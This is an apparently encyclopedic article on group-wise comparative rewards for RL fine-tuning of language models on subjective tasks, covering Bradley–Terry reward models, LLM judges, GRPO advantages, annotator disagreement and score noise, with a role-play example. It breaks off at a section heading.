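# Group-Wise Comparative Rewards for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning on Subjective Tasks

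## Reward models, judges and group-based reinforcement learning

Group-wise comparative rewards are a way to train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks where no program can check the answer, such as role-play dialogue or fiction. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. On these subjective tasks, the reward usually comes from a second model that scores one output at a time. Group-wise methods, which researchers have been publishing since 2025, have the second model compare several outputs for the same prompt and base the rewards on that comparison.

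Tasks with checkable answers rarely need a reward model or a judge, because a few lines of code can compare a calculation with the known result or run a program's tests. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* that high-quality rewards come mainly from rule-based checks like these or from environments with clear conditions. For other tasks, the criteria are more varied and there is often no reference answer.

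Simple automatic measures make poor rewards. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write long answers. The reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's word sequence reappears in the output. GPT-4 graded the model's answers from 1 to 5, and the average fell from 3.59 before training to 3.37 after. With a learned reward model instead of ROUGE-L, the same algorithm reached 3.99, though human readers found those answers wordy and the grade is probably somewhat inflated.

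### One training step

The policy is the model being trained, and a response is an output it samples for a prompt. For example, a prompt in *CPO* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of role-play dialogue, casts the policy as Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend, who is lounging in a peach tree on the eve of a heavenly banquet. He has just flicked a peach stone into the user's jade flask and asked why the user bears a mark that he himself carved five hundred years ago. The user staggers, nearly drops the flask and denies having any mark. The policy has to write Sun Wukong's next line.

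At the start of the step, the policy samples several responses to this prompt, which form a group. Sampling is random, so the responses differ. One might explain the mark, and another might threaten the user. A reward model then gives each response a reward. The algorithm uses the rewards to compute an advantage for each response, a number that sets how strongly the update will raise or lower that response's probability. The algorithm then updates the policy's weights, and the next step starts with new prompts and responses from the updated policy.

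Ye and colleagues sampled groups of 16 responses per prompt, while *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which trained on role-play and writing, used groups of four. With 32 prompts per step over 120 steps, even that fairly small run produced more than 15,000 responses, far too many for people to rate during training.

Suppose the policy samples four replies for Sun Wukong, A to D, and a model that reads them one at a time scores them 0.82, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.75. These numbers are invented, but their spread is typical. When Li, Chen and colleagues scored 128 writing responses against a general rubric, scores for the same prompt had a standard deviation of 0.026, almost exactly that of these four. Their scoring instructions also put all scores from 0.70 to 0.84 in a single band, "clearly good".

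### Reward models that output a number

One kind of reward model outputs only a score. To build one, engineers take a pretrained language model, replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single value, and usually train the result on people's preferences between responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, describes the standard method. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine responses yield 36 comparisons. OpenAI trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on these pairs. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scored each response individually.

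The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the scores with the preferences. If responses a and b to a prompt x have rewards r(x, a) and r(x, b), the probability that a person prefers a is

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big)$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give even odds, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent. Training looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable, so for each pair in which a person preferred y_w to y_l it minimises

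$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Both formulas use only the difference between the rewards of two replies to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every reply to only the Sun Wukong prompt therefore changes no predicted preference. More generally, r(x, y) + c(x) fits the data exactly as well as r(x, y) for any function c of the prompt, so the data determine Bradley–Terry rewards only up to a constant for each prompt.

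In principle, this freedom is harmless for training a policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions that differ only by such a c(x) lead to the same optimal policy under the usual objective, which is expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model. On any one prompt, c(x) adds the same amount to every policy's expected reward, so it does not change how the policies rank.

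Bradley–Terry training leaves free a constant added to all of a prompt's scores, so nothing in the loss makes 0.82 for Sun Wukong better than 0.60 for a detective in another scene. In practice, these constants do seem to carry some information about which prompts drew good responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, pooled responses to many prompts, kept the 30 percent with the highest scores and looked up how helpful people had rated them. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the mean score of separate reference responses to the same prompt, which preserves the rankings within each prompt. The average helpfulness of the selected responses fell for all six of the main reward models they tested, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Three of the six had learned from preference pairs, and two of those three showed the largest drops.

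A model that outputs a number can also learn from ratings. Li, Chang and colleagues built PrefBERT, a small model that takes a reference answer and a response and predicts the rating a person would give the response, rescaled from 1–5 to 0–1. Ratings determine the level of the scores, but they require people to give absolute grades.

### Judges that write a verdict

The other kind of reward model is a judge, or generative reward model, which is a language model that evaluates responses by generating text. It may be a general-purpose model with suitable instructions or a model trained specifically to judge. In Liu and colleagues' system, the judge writes the principles that matter for the request and then a critique, from which software extracts a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for each response. The judge in *EvoRS* scores each rubric item between 0 and 1, and in the simplest case the reward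 is the average of these scores.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes judges that write critiques from judges that output a probability instead. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a common version of the second kind in *RRC*. The judge's prompt contains a response and a reference response, and the reward is the probability the judge assigns to the word that marks the response as better than the reference.

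A written critique gives a person more to inspect than a bare number, but sampling the critique can make the score vary. A score-output model always returns the same number for the same response, whereas a judge that samples its critique may return 0.82 on one reading and 0.78 on the next, a variation known as score noise. Liu and colleagues use this variation by sampling several critiques and adding up the scores, which gives finer distinctions than a single whole number can.

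### From rewards to advantages

Much of the work on comparative rewards builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. A response then gets credit for doing better than expected. GRPO drops the second network and takes the average reward of the group as the expectation. For a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

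$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The mean for the four Sun Wukong replies is 0.79. The squared deviations add up to 0.0026, and dividing by four gives a variance of 0.00065, so the standard deviation is about 0.0255.

| Reply | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.03 | 1.18 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0 |
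| D | 0.75 | −0.04 | −1.57 |

(Some software divides the squared deviations by G − 1 instead of G. The advantages then shrink to 1.02, 0.34, 0 and −1.36, with the same proportions.)

The update will push the policy towards A, weakly towards B and firmly away from D, although the judge rated all four clearly good. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the advantages, because the mean rises by the same amount. GRPO therefore removes the free constant that Bradley–Terry training leaves in the rewards, along with any information it carried about the prompt. GRPO also removes the scale of the rewards, so scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.20 would produce the same four advantages, even though they indicate one very good reply and one bad one.

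Some researchers leave out the division for this reason. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) subtracts only the mean, on the grounds that dividing by the standard deviation can amplify small reward differences and make updates unstable. Replies A to D would then have the advantages in the third column, and the more spread-out group would have advantages ten times as large. If all rewards in a group are equal, every deviation from the mean is zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward part of the update.

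The advantages enter the objective that GRPO maximises. A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and token t of response i contributes the term

$$\ell_{i,t} = \min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)$$

GRPO averages these terms over the tokens of each response, then over the responses in the group, then over the prompts. With that average written as ℓ̄, the objective is

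$$J = \bar{\ell} - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$ The ratio ρ is the probability of token t under the policy as it now stands, divided by its probability under the policy that sampled the response. With a positive advantage the objective grows as the token becomes more likely, and with a negative one as it becomes less likely. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability much beyond a factor of 1 ± ε in a single step. Ye and colleagues set the lower margin to 0.2 and the upper one to 0.28. The last term, weighted by β, penalises the policy for drifting from a reference model, normally the policy as it was before reinforcement learning.

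A_i has no token index, so every token of a response gets the same credit (*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, 2026). If reply A opens with a good joke and ends on a cliché, the update treats both as 1.18 standard deviations above average.

### Where a comparison can enter

Papers use "relative" and "comparative" for comparisons made at different stages: when engineers train the reward model, when the judge evaluates the policy's responses, or when the algorithm computes the advantages. GRPO compares rewards at the last stage, after the responses have been scored, so a comparative judge can still add information.

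Bradley–Terry training compares responses in a dataset, usually before policy training begins. GRPO always compares responses when it computes advantages, wherever the rewards came from, but it uses only the reward values and not the text. In group-wise scoring, the judge receives the text of several responses together and uses it to assign their rewards. Training runs combine these kinds of comparison in different ways.

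| Training run | Reward model trained on preference pairs for this purpose | Judge sees several of the policy's responses together | Advantage relative to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, with PPO | yes | no | no |
| Li, Chang and colleagues, with a learned preference model | yes | no | yes |
| Li, Chen and colleagues | no, a general model with instructions | no | yes |
| Ye and colleagues | no, a general model with instructions | yes | yes |

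*DeepSeekMath* recommends GRPO partly because group-relative advantages suit reward models trained on comparisons. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes neither the advantages nor the reward model's training loss. But a system can use both and still have its reward model score each response separately. The instructions in *EvoRS* explicitly forbid scoring criteria that would require the judge to compare a response with others it has not seen, and only GRPO and the diagnostic tools use the group.

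The word "pointwise" is also ambiguous. Most authors use it for sample-wise scoring, in which the judge sees only one response. Liu and colleagues use it for any method that ends with a separate number for each response, and their judge can have all the responses in its prompt when it writes the critique. Whether scoring is group-wise depends on which responses the judge has read, not on whether it returns a winner, an ordering or a set of scores.

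In the running example, a sample-wise judge scores reply A 0.82 without seeing reply B. It reads the two replies separately, and GRPO compares only the resulting scores, which differ by 0.02. A judge that reads the whole group, as in the Comparative Policy Optimization of Ye and colleagues, can compare A's joke with B's before scoring either. A's reward then depends on the other replies in the group, and could fall if a better reply replaced D. Li, Chen and colleagues list this dependence among the main risks of ranking a whole set, along with long prompts and sensitivity to the order of the responses.

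## What reward ambiguity means in subjective tasks

Researchers present group-wise scoring as a remedy for ambiguous rewards, but rewards can be ambiguous for several reasons. People may disagree about which of two responses is better. The criterion may be too vague to decide between them. Or one response may be better, but the judge doesn't pick it consistently. Papers on subjective tasks often treat these problems as one, although they require different remedies.

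After Sun Wukong asks about the mark, his next reply could be witty or tender, and either would suit the character and the scene. In the witty version, he says that anyone who denies everything while dropping the evidence would make a poor thief, and he offers lessons. In the tender version, he stops joking and says he carved the mark so that he would recognise an old friend in any later life.

Suppose the judge has to decide which reply explains the mark. Only the tender one does, so a judge that picks the witty one is wrong. If such mistakes are random, taking the majority of several readings reduces them. A judge that is right 70 percent of the time on each independent reading is right about 90 percent of the time with a majority of nine. Repeating the same reading doesn't remove a fixed bias, such as favouring whichever reply comes first, but swapping the order can expose it.

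Suppose the instruction is only to pick the better role-play. One reader takes "better" to mean livelier dialogue and chooses the witty reply. Another takes it to mean moving the story forward and chooses the tender one. These two readers may have the same tastes, and might agree if they were told the user had asked for a comedy. More verdicts under the same instruction would only show how often people interpret it each way.

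Suppose 100 readers answer a clear question about which of two replies they enjoy more, and 60 choose the witty one. The sampling error is about 5 percentage points. With 10,000 readers, it would be about half a point. Collecting more judgments makes the estimate of the split more precise but doesn't reduce the disagreement among readers.

A single verdict rarely shows why evaluators disagree. In 1975 Chuck Ross retyped *Steps*, a novel by Jerzy Kosinski that had won the National Book Award, and submitted it to publishers under a pseudonym. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) quotes the rejection from Houghton Mifflin, whose readers admired the writing and style. They may have had different tastes from the prize jury, applied a different criterion, such as whether the book would sell, or misjudged the book.

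### How far people agree

Studies of agreement usually report a statistic such as kappa or alpha, which corrects for chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Two people choosing between two equally popular options would agree half the time by chance, so a raw agreement of 80 percent gives a kappa of 0.6.

Agreement values are low for ordinary chatbot requests. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets that keep every annotator's verdict. In MultiPref, four people compared the two responses in each of 10,000 pairs. They diverged on about 39 percent of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.27. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response separately from 1 to 5. The preferences implied by those scores diverged on 24 percent of 12,000 pairs, with a kappa of 0.39. (Both counts leave out pairs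 on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference.) *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) had new annotators judge conversational pairs from an older dataset. Their alpha was 0.25, and they matched the original labels 59 percent of the time.

Results vary more in creative writing and depend heavily on who is reading. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers made 10,920 pairwise judgements of literary excerpts. Agreement on writing quality reached a kappa of 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08 among the general readers. When the AI text came from prompting alone, the trained readers favoured the human writers nearly eightfold, while the general readers clearly favoured the AI. Adding readers to either group would make that group's preference more certain,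 but it would not resolve the disagreement between the groups.

Other studies find higher agreement. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), three expert annotators compared stories from a trained model with stories from its 4-billion-parameter baseline, and each pair of annotators agreed on 77 to 85 percent of overall preferences. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* also cites a 2004 study that found extremely high agreement on the creativity of teenagers' essays, poems and stories. Agreement is probably easier in these cases because the quality varies more. The responses in a GRPO group all come from one policy, so fewer of them are clearly better than the others.

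Naming a criterion does not guarantee agreement either. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects kappas from earlier work in which experts gave stories a pass or fail on specific tests. Agreement was 0.66 for theme, 0.44 for voice, 0.39 for pacing, and 0.27 for coherence, which sounds like the least subjective of the four.

To find out why people diverge, Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs and labelled the causes, allowing several per pair.

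| Cause of divergence | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

One underspecified prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response introduced itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other printed a database prompt and waited for input. Both are fair readings of the request. Another prompt asked for a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", and the annotators understood the task but liked different poems. Disputes over errors come closest to the case where a correct answer exists, but people can still overlook a mistake or weigh it differently. These account for a minority of the disputes. The boundaries between causes are not sharp. When three of the researchers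 labelled the causes independently, their agreement, measured by kappa, was just under 0.6.

This evidence counts against the assumption, made in majority voting, that dissenting labels are noise around a true answer. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) draws the same conclusion from earlier studies, calling disagreement a structural property of creative evaluation.

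Reward models largely fail to distinguish these disputes from agreement. Zhang and colleagues trained one on averaged or majority HelpSteer2 scores and measured the gap between its scores for the two responses in each pair. The mean gap was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when some annotators significantly preferred each response, and 0.86 when most saw a tie. A large gap is therefore weak evidence that people agree on which response is better.

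### Reward models on role-play

Role-play allows a different test, of how well reward models do when annotators mostly agree on the answer. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of dialogues, each with two candidate next lines for a character. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the line people chose above the other, so guessing yields 50 percent.

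The benchmark has seven sub-tasks. Three annotators with at least a master's degree in natural language processing kept a pair of lines only if one was better on at least one dimension and no worse on the others. In a batch of 1,000 candidate pairs, 713 passed an automatic check, and the annotators kept 172 of those. The witty and tender replies might well have been rejected, since one is funnier and the other does more for the story.

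Ding and colleagues tested 17 open reward models. The best, InternLM2-20B-Reward, averaged 70.6 percent accuracy, and two scored below 50. General-purpose judges did no better: GPT-4o reached 69.1 percent, GPT-5 67.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 65.2. Newer judges may do better. The table gives the mean accuracy of the 17 models on each sub-task, alongside that of RoleRM, the reward model Ding and colleagues trained.

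| Sub-task | What the better line does | Mean of 17 open models (%) | RoleRM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role consistency | keeps the character's identity and tone | 56.8 | 80.3 |
| Narrative | opens, advances or ties together the story | 59.6 | 90.7 |
| Attractiveness | holds the user's interest | 61.0 | 88.2 |
| Multi-turn coherence | fits what was said earlier | 61.5 | 82.5 |
| Instruction following | obeys, or refuses in character | 63.4 | 94.0 |
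| Scene transition | moves smoothly in time or place | 64.4 | 90.9 |
| Safety | avoids unsafe content | 65.4 | 91.5 |

Most of the failures must come from the reward models rather than from disagreement among readers, because the pairs passed such a strict filter. If differences in taste explained the poor results, attractiveness should be clearly the hardest sub-task. Instead, role consistency has the lowest mean and is also RoleRM's weakest sub-task, even though a reader can check it against the character's profile. Gaps of a few points mean little, though, because the pattern of scores implies only about 50 to 70 pairs per sub-task.

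The benchmark's construction also shows how much disagreement can come from surface features. The better lines came from human-written dialogue in books, films and television, while models wrote many of the worse ones. Some annotators marked down the human lines because they looked less polished. After a model paraphrased the lines into a similar style, the annotators' disagreement rate fell from 14.2 to 2.8 percent. This makes the test cleaner, but readers' tastes include style, so the paraphrasing may also have removed some real disagreement.

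Ding and colleagues trained RoleRM with a method they call Continuous Implicit Preferences. In about 35,000 sessions, annotators ranked five replies to the same dialogue, choosing the best and worst first. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs from these rankings, using the standard Bradley–Terry method. Training only on the four pairs of replies adjacent in rank did not converge reliably, which Ding and colleagues attributed to the weak signal from such close calls. Using all ten pairs, or only those that included the best or worst reply, worked better, and removing uncertain labels by majority vote made training steadier. When several experts rechecked the uncertain cases, they confirmed only the best and worst replies, because even experienced annotators found it hard to rank all five.

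With additional open data, RoleRM reached 88.3 percent, which is 17.7 percentage points above the best existing model, or about 25 percent in relative terms. Much of the gain may come from making the criteria less vague. The people ranking the training replies used the benchmark's own seven dimensions, and their guidelines settled many close cases in advance. For example, replies over about 80 words usually lost marks, and if every reply was mediocre, the best was the one most likely to keep the conversation going. RoleRM shows that a small model can learn a shared standard, but not whether users share it. RoleRM scores each reply alone, so a policy trained with it would still receive sample-wise rewards.

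### A margin for doubtful pairs

Cleaning labels takes many annotators. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, changed the training loss instead. The usual Bradley–Terry loss treats every pair alike, whether the annotator saw a gulf between the replies or hesitated. Their version subtracts a margin M from the difference in rewards:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - M\big)$$

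A positive M raises the gap required between the preferred reply y_w and the rejected reply y_l, and a negative M lowers it. If the current gap is 1, the ordinary loss is 0.31. The loss rises to 0.47 with M = 0.5 and falls to 0.20 with M = −0.5. The push to widen the gap is about twice as strong with M = 0.5 as with M = −0.5.

Earlier methods asked people how much better one response was. The Act-Adaptive Margin gets M from the reward model, which can still predict text:

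$$M = L(y_l) - L(y_w), \qquad L(y) = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

L(y) is large when the model assigns a reply low probability. M is therefore high when the model assigns the preferred reply a higher probability than the rejected one, and low when it assigns the rejected reply the higher probability. A second term in the loss keeps training the model to write role-play, so that these probabilities stay informative. As written, the formula also gives a higher M when the rejected reply is long, because it sums over more words.

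Fang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on expert-labelled pairs, 4,873 for knowledge of the character and 4,600 for attractiveness. They tested the models on 1,000 pairs with characters from the training data and 1,000 with new characters.

| Training method | Knowledge consistency (%) | Attractiveness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 56.5 | 55.1 |
| With the margin alone | 65.0 | 61.5 |
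| With the margin and the writing term | 68.6 | 66.4 |
| With extra pairs the model labelled itself | 69.4 | 68.2 |

With new characters, the Bradley–Terry models scored 50.8 and 52.0 percent, close to chance, while the full method scored 64.4 and 62.6 percent. Policy training showed a similar difference. Training a 7-billion-parameter policy on preference pairs from the Bradley–Terry models raised its average on the role-play benchmark CharacterEval from 3.25 to 3.26. With the margin and the writing term, the average reached 3.58.

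*Act-Adaptive Margin* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the later conference paper, reports improvements over Bradley–Terry of 4.85 percent on role-play and 2.95 percent on general tasks, smaller than the roughly 13 points in the first version. The margin seems to help, but how much depends heavily on the setup.

Its effect on ambiguity is also narrower than the name suggests, because M measures whether a label matches the model's prediction, not whether people agree on the label. Suppose an annotator preferred the tender reply, but the model scores the witty one as more natural for Sun Wukong. M is then negative, and training gives that pair less weight. This is sensible if the annotator made a mistake, but if the annotator belongs to a minority who really prefer tenderness, it discounts their preference.

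### Reward models on stories

Longer fiction exposes errors that repeating the judgment would not fix. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) assembles 1,133 story premises, each with one preferred story and three rejected ones, so guessing would pick the preferred story 25 percent of the time. GPT-4o did best among existing models with 66.3 percent, and the best conventional reward model reached 49.7 percent. InternLM2-20B-Reward, which led the open models on RoleRMBench, did worse than guessing at 21.3 percent, and another reward model got 14.9 percent.

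A judge that picked at random among the four stories would score about 25 percent. Scores well below that suggest a consistent preference for the wrong stories, and Xia and colleagues found a likely cause, which is that existing reward models tended to pick machine-written fiction. The reward models did much worse on the 509 items in which a person wrote the preferred story and language models wrote the other three.

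Xia and colleagues then trained their own reward model on about 100,000 pairs and reached 75.0 percent on the benchmark. Some pairs consisted of two human stories ranked by readership figures. Many others consisted of a human story and a version that a model had deliberately made worse, or of two continuations, only one of which was written with access to the human original. A first attempt, which used human continuations as the preferred texts, stayed below 30 percent, perhaps because the model learned superficial signs of human writing instead of quality.

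Even this benchmark's answers are less certain than a single accuracy figure suggests. In 91 of 600 cases, annotators were unsure whether the human-written story was the best, and Xia and colleagues dropped those cases. For another 624 premises, language models wrote all the stories and four judge models ranked them. People fully annotated the 230 cases where the judges' rankings conflicted strongly. In the rest, people checked the judges' combined ranking and kept it if they could not decide. Some of the "human" preferences are therefore model rankings that annotators did not change.

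For *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) had professional screenwriters label 500 pairs of stories as a test set. A Bradley–Terry model with 32 billion parameters agreed with the screenwriters on 54.1 percent of pairs. A judge of the same size that read both stories together and wrote an analysis before choosing agreed on 68.3 percent, compared with 62.0 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet and 60.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The result favours comparison, but it does not isolate the effect of seeing both stories, because the judge also differed from the Bradley–Terry model in its written reasoning and its training. Li, Lei and colleagues acknowledge that their judge reflects the preferences of its particular annotators.

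### What comparison can repair

The strongest argument for comparing replies is that it can correct for a judge's inconsistent use of a scale. Suppose a judge would normally give the witty reply 0.78 and the tender one 0.82, but this time writes a lenient critique of the witty reply and gives it 0.85. Scoring the replies separately then puts them in the wrong order. If the judge reads both in one prompt, leniency that affects both equally cancels out. A bias towards machine-written prose or towards the first reply would not cancel out, because it affects one reply more than the other.

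Comparing replies could plausibly help when the criteria are vague, but this is less certain. Seeing two replies side by side makes it easier to notice a relevant difference, such as that one explains the mark and the other doesn't. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* quotes Zou and Xu's (2026) argument that a rubric fixes its dimensions in advance, while good creative work can succeed in ways the rubric's designer never anticipated. A judge that compares whole replies can take such qualities into account, but it can also change its criterion from one pair to the next, rewarding wit in one comparison and plot in another. Stating the reply's purpose would address the vagueness more directly.

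The human studies show that comparison does little to reduce disagreement. The general readers had a kappa of only 0.08 even though they were comparing excerpts rather than scoring them separately. In the data that Zhang and colleagues examined, annotators who compared responses agreed less than those who scored each one alone. The two groups judged different material, so this does not show that comparison makes agreement worse, but there is no sign that comparison produced agreement either.

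A comparative judge can hide disagreement among readers, because its instructions often force it to pick a winner. Zhang and colleagues found that judging models consistently picked one response even when people were divided. GRPO can then magnify the difference, because it discards the scale of the rewards. If 51 percent of readers prefer one of two replies and the rewards are 0.51 and 0.49, GRPO assigns advantages of +1 and −1, the same as it would if the preference were unanimous.

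Dealing with disagreement requires knowing who prefers what, or at least how divided people are. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that predict a distribution of opinions instead of a single value. These models were better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A developer could use these predictions to give the witty and tender replies equal rewards, so that training favours neither.

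## Why independent scores give an unstable training signal

A judge's changing leniency is a reason to compare responses only if it harms training when the judge scores them separately. According to Ye and colleagues, a response's score varies between calls, similar responses get close scores, and GRPO's normalisation then turns small errors in the scores into large errors in the advantages. In their example, a response scores 0.8 on one call and 0.7 or 0.9 on another.

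The four Sun Wukong replies show how these steps combine. Suppose the judge gives reply A 0.72 instead of 0.82, while the other scores stay the same. The group's mean falls from 0.79 to 0.765, and its standard deviation rises from 0.0255 to 0.032.

| Reply | Original score | Original advantage | New score | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 1.18 | 0.72 | −1.41 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 1.09 |
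| C | 0.79 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| D | 0.75 | −1.57 | 0.75 | −0.47 |

The best reply now scores lowest, so the update makes it less likely. The judge's assessment has hardly changed, since 0.82 and 0.72 would both count as "clearly good" under the scoring instructions in *EvoRS*. The error also changes the other replies' advantages. C's goes from neutral to positive, and D's penalty shrinks by more than two-thirds.

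### How much scores vary

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open judges three times each on the same material, with the same prompt and settings. When the judges decided whether a summary was consistent with its source article, agreement between a judge's own runs, measured by alpha, was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3. When rating from 1 to 5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 repeated their coherence ratings fairly reliably, but their fluency ratings varied a great deal.

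Greedy decoding, in which the judge always outputs its most probable token instead of sampling, can make a score repeatable without making it robust to wording. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 60 travel plans for parties of two to eight people and made 55 versions of each, reordering or paraphrasing the text but keeping the itinerary and its quality. With greedy decoding, Gemini-3-Flash gave an unchanged plan the same score five times out of five. But across the reworded versions of medium- and high-quality plans for eight people, its scores had a standard deviation of about 1.25 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores from two other judges, Qwen3.5-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, varied even when the text was identical.

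These figures apply only loosely to fiction. A train connection is equally good wherever a travel plan mentions it, but the quality of a joke depends partly on its order and wording. Some variation that would be noise for a travel plan would therefore be a legitimate difference between two replies for Sun Wukong.

### A model of score noise

A simple model shows how much noise it takes to spoil the training signal. Let response i have quality q_i, and let the judge's score be

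$$r_i = q_i + e_i$$

where the error e_i averages zero and is independent of the quality and of the other errors. Within a group, the qualities have standard deviation s_q and the errors have standard deviation s_e. Variances of independent quantities add up, so the scores have variance s_q² + s_e².

The noise is unrelated to quality, so the covariance between score and quality is just the variance of quality, s_q². Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

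$$\mathrm{corr}(r,q) = \frac{s_q^2}{s_q\sqrt{s_q^2+s_e^2}} = \frac{s_q}{\sqrt{s_q^2+s_e^2}}$$

If noise and quality vary equally, the correlation is 0.71. If the noise varies twice as much as the quality, it is 0.45.

The model also gives the chance that the judge puts two responses in the wrong order. Suppose one is better by a gap d. The scores reverse the order if the worse response's error exceeds the better one's by more than d. The difference between two independent errors has standard deviation √2·s_e, so if the errors follow a normal distribution,

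$$P(\text{wrong order}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}\,s_e}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Replies A and B differ by 0.02. If that is their real difference in quality and the noise is 0.05, the judge gets them the wrong way round about 39 percent of the time, which is not much better than tossing a coin. With a gap of 0.10, the figure is 8 percent.

A noise level of 0.05 is plausible for some judges but too high for others. The *EvoRS* judge's scores for the same prompt had a standard deviation of only 0.026, and noise cannot be larger than the observed spread because it is part of that spread. If half of the variance in those scores were noise, s_e would be about 0.018, and the judge would misorder A and B 22 percent of the time.

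The model covers only errors that vary between readings. The quality q_i is the average score the judge would give over many readings, so it includes any consistent bias, such as a preference for long replies.

### Why the problem grows during training

Training makes the favoured responses more likely, so the policy's responses tend to become more alike. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave an average of 5.28 distinct answers per prompt on a novelty benchmark before training, and 2.08 after GRPO with a quality reward alone.

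The table shows what the noise model predicts as differences in quality shrink while the noise stays at 0.05. The last column assumes that quality also follows a normal distribution.

| Spread of quality | Spread of scores | Correlation of score with quality | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.112 | 0.89 | 15% |
| 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.71 | 25% |
| 0.025 | 0.056 | 0.45 | 35% |
| 0.01 | 0.051 | 0.20 | 44% |

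GRPO divides by the spread of scores, so the advantages have the same overall size in every row. Quality accounts for 80 percent of their variance in the top row but only 4 percent in the bottom row, where the policy receives an equally large update in an almost random direction. The spread of scores barely changes between the last two rows, so it is a poor indicator of this problem.

Zheng and colleagues calculate how often GRPO gets the sign of an advantage right under the same kind of noise. For a response one standard deviation from the group's mean quality, the probability is

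$$P(\text{correct sign}) = \Phi\left(\frac{s_q/s_e}{\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right)$$

With 16 responses per group, this is 85 percent when quality and noise vary equally, and 58 percent when quality varies a fifth as much as noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, with the noise held fixed, the minimum error in GRPO's estimate of the right update is inversely proportional to the variance of a prompt's rewards. Halving the standard deviation of the rewards therefore quadruples that minimum.

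Coarse scores fail in a different way, by producing ties. Suppose a rubric awards one point for staying in character and one for explaining the mark. Once every reply does both, all the scores are equal and GRPO gets no training signal from the group, a failure named in the title of *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026). *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) observed this saturation with fixed rubrics, and recommends watching for a loss of spread within groups instead of a low average reward. Finer scores would break the ties, but if the replies are equally good, the differences in score would be noise.

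### ArenaRL's measurement

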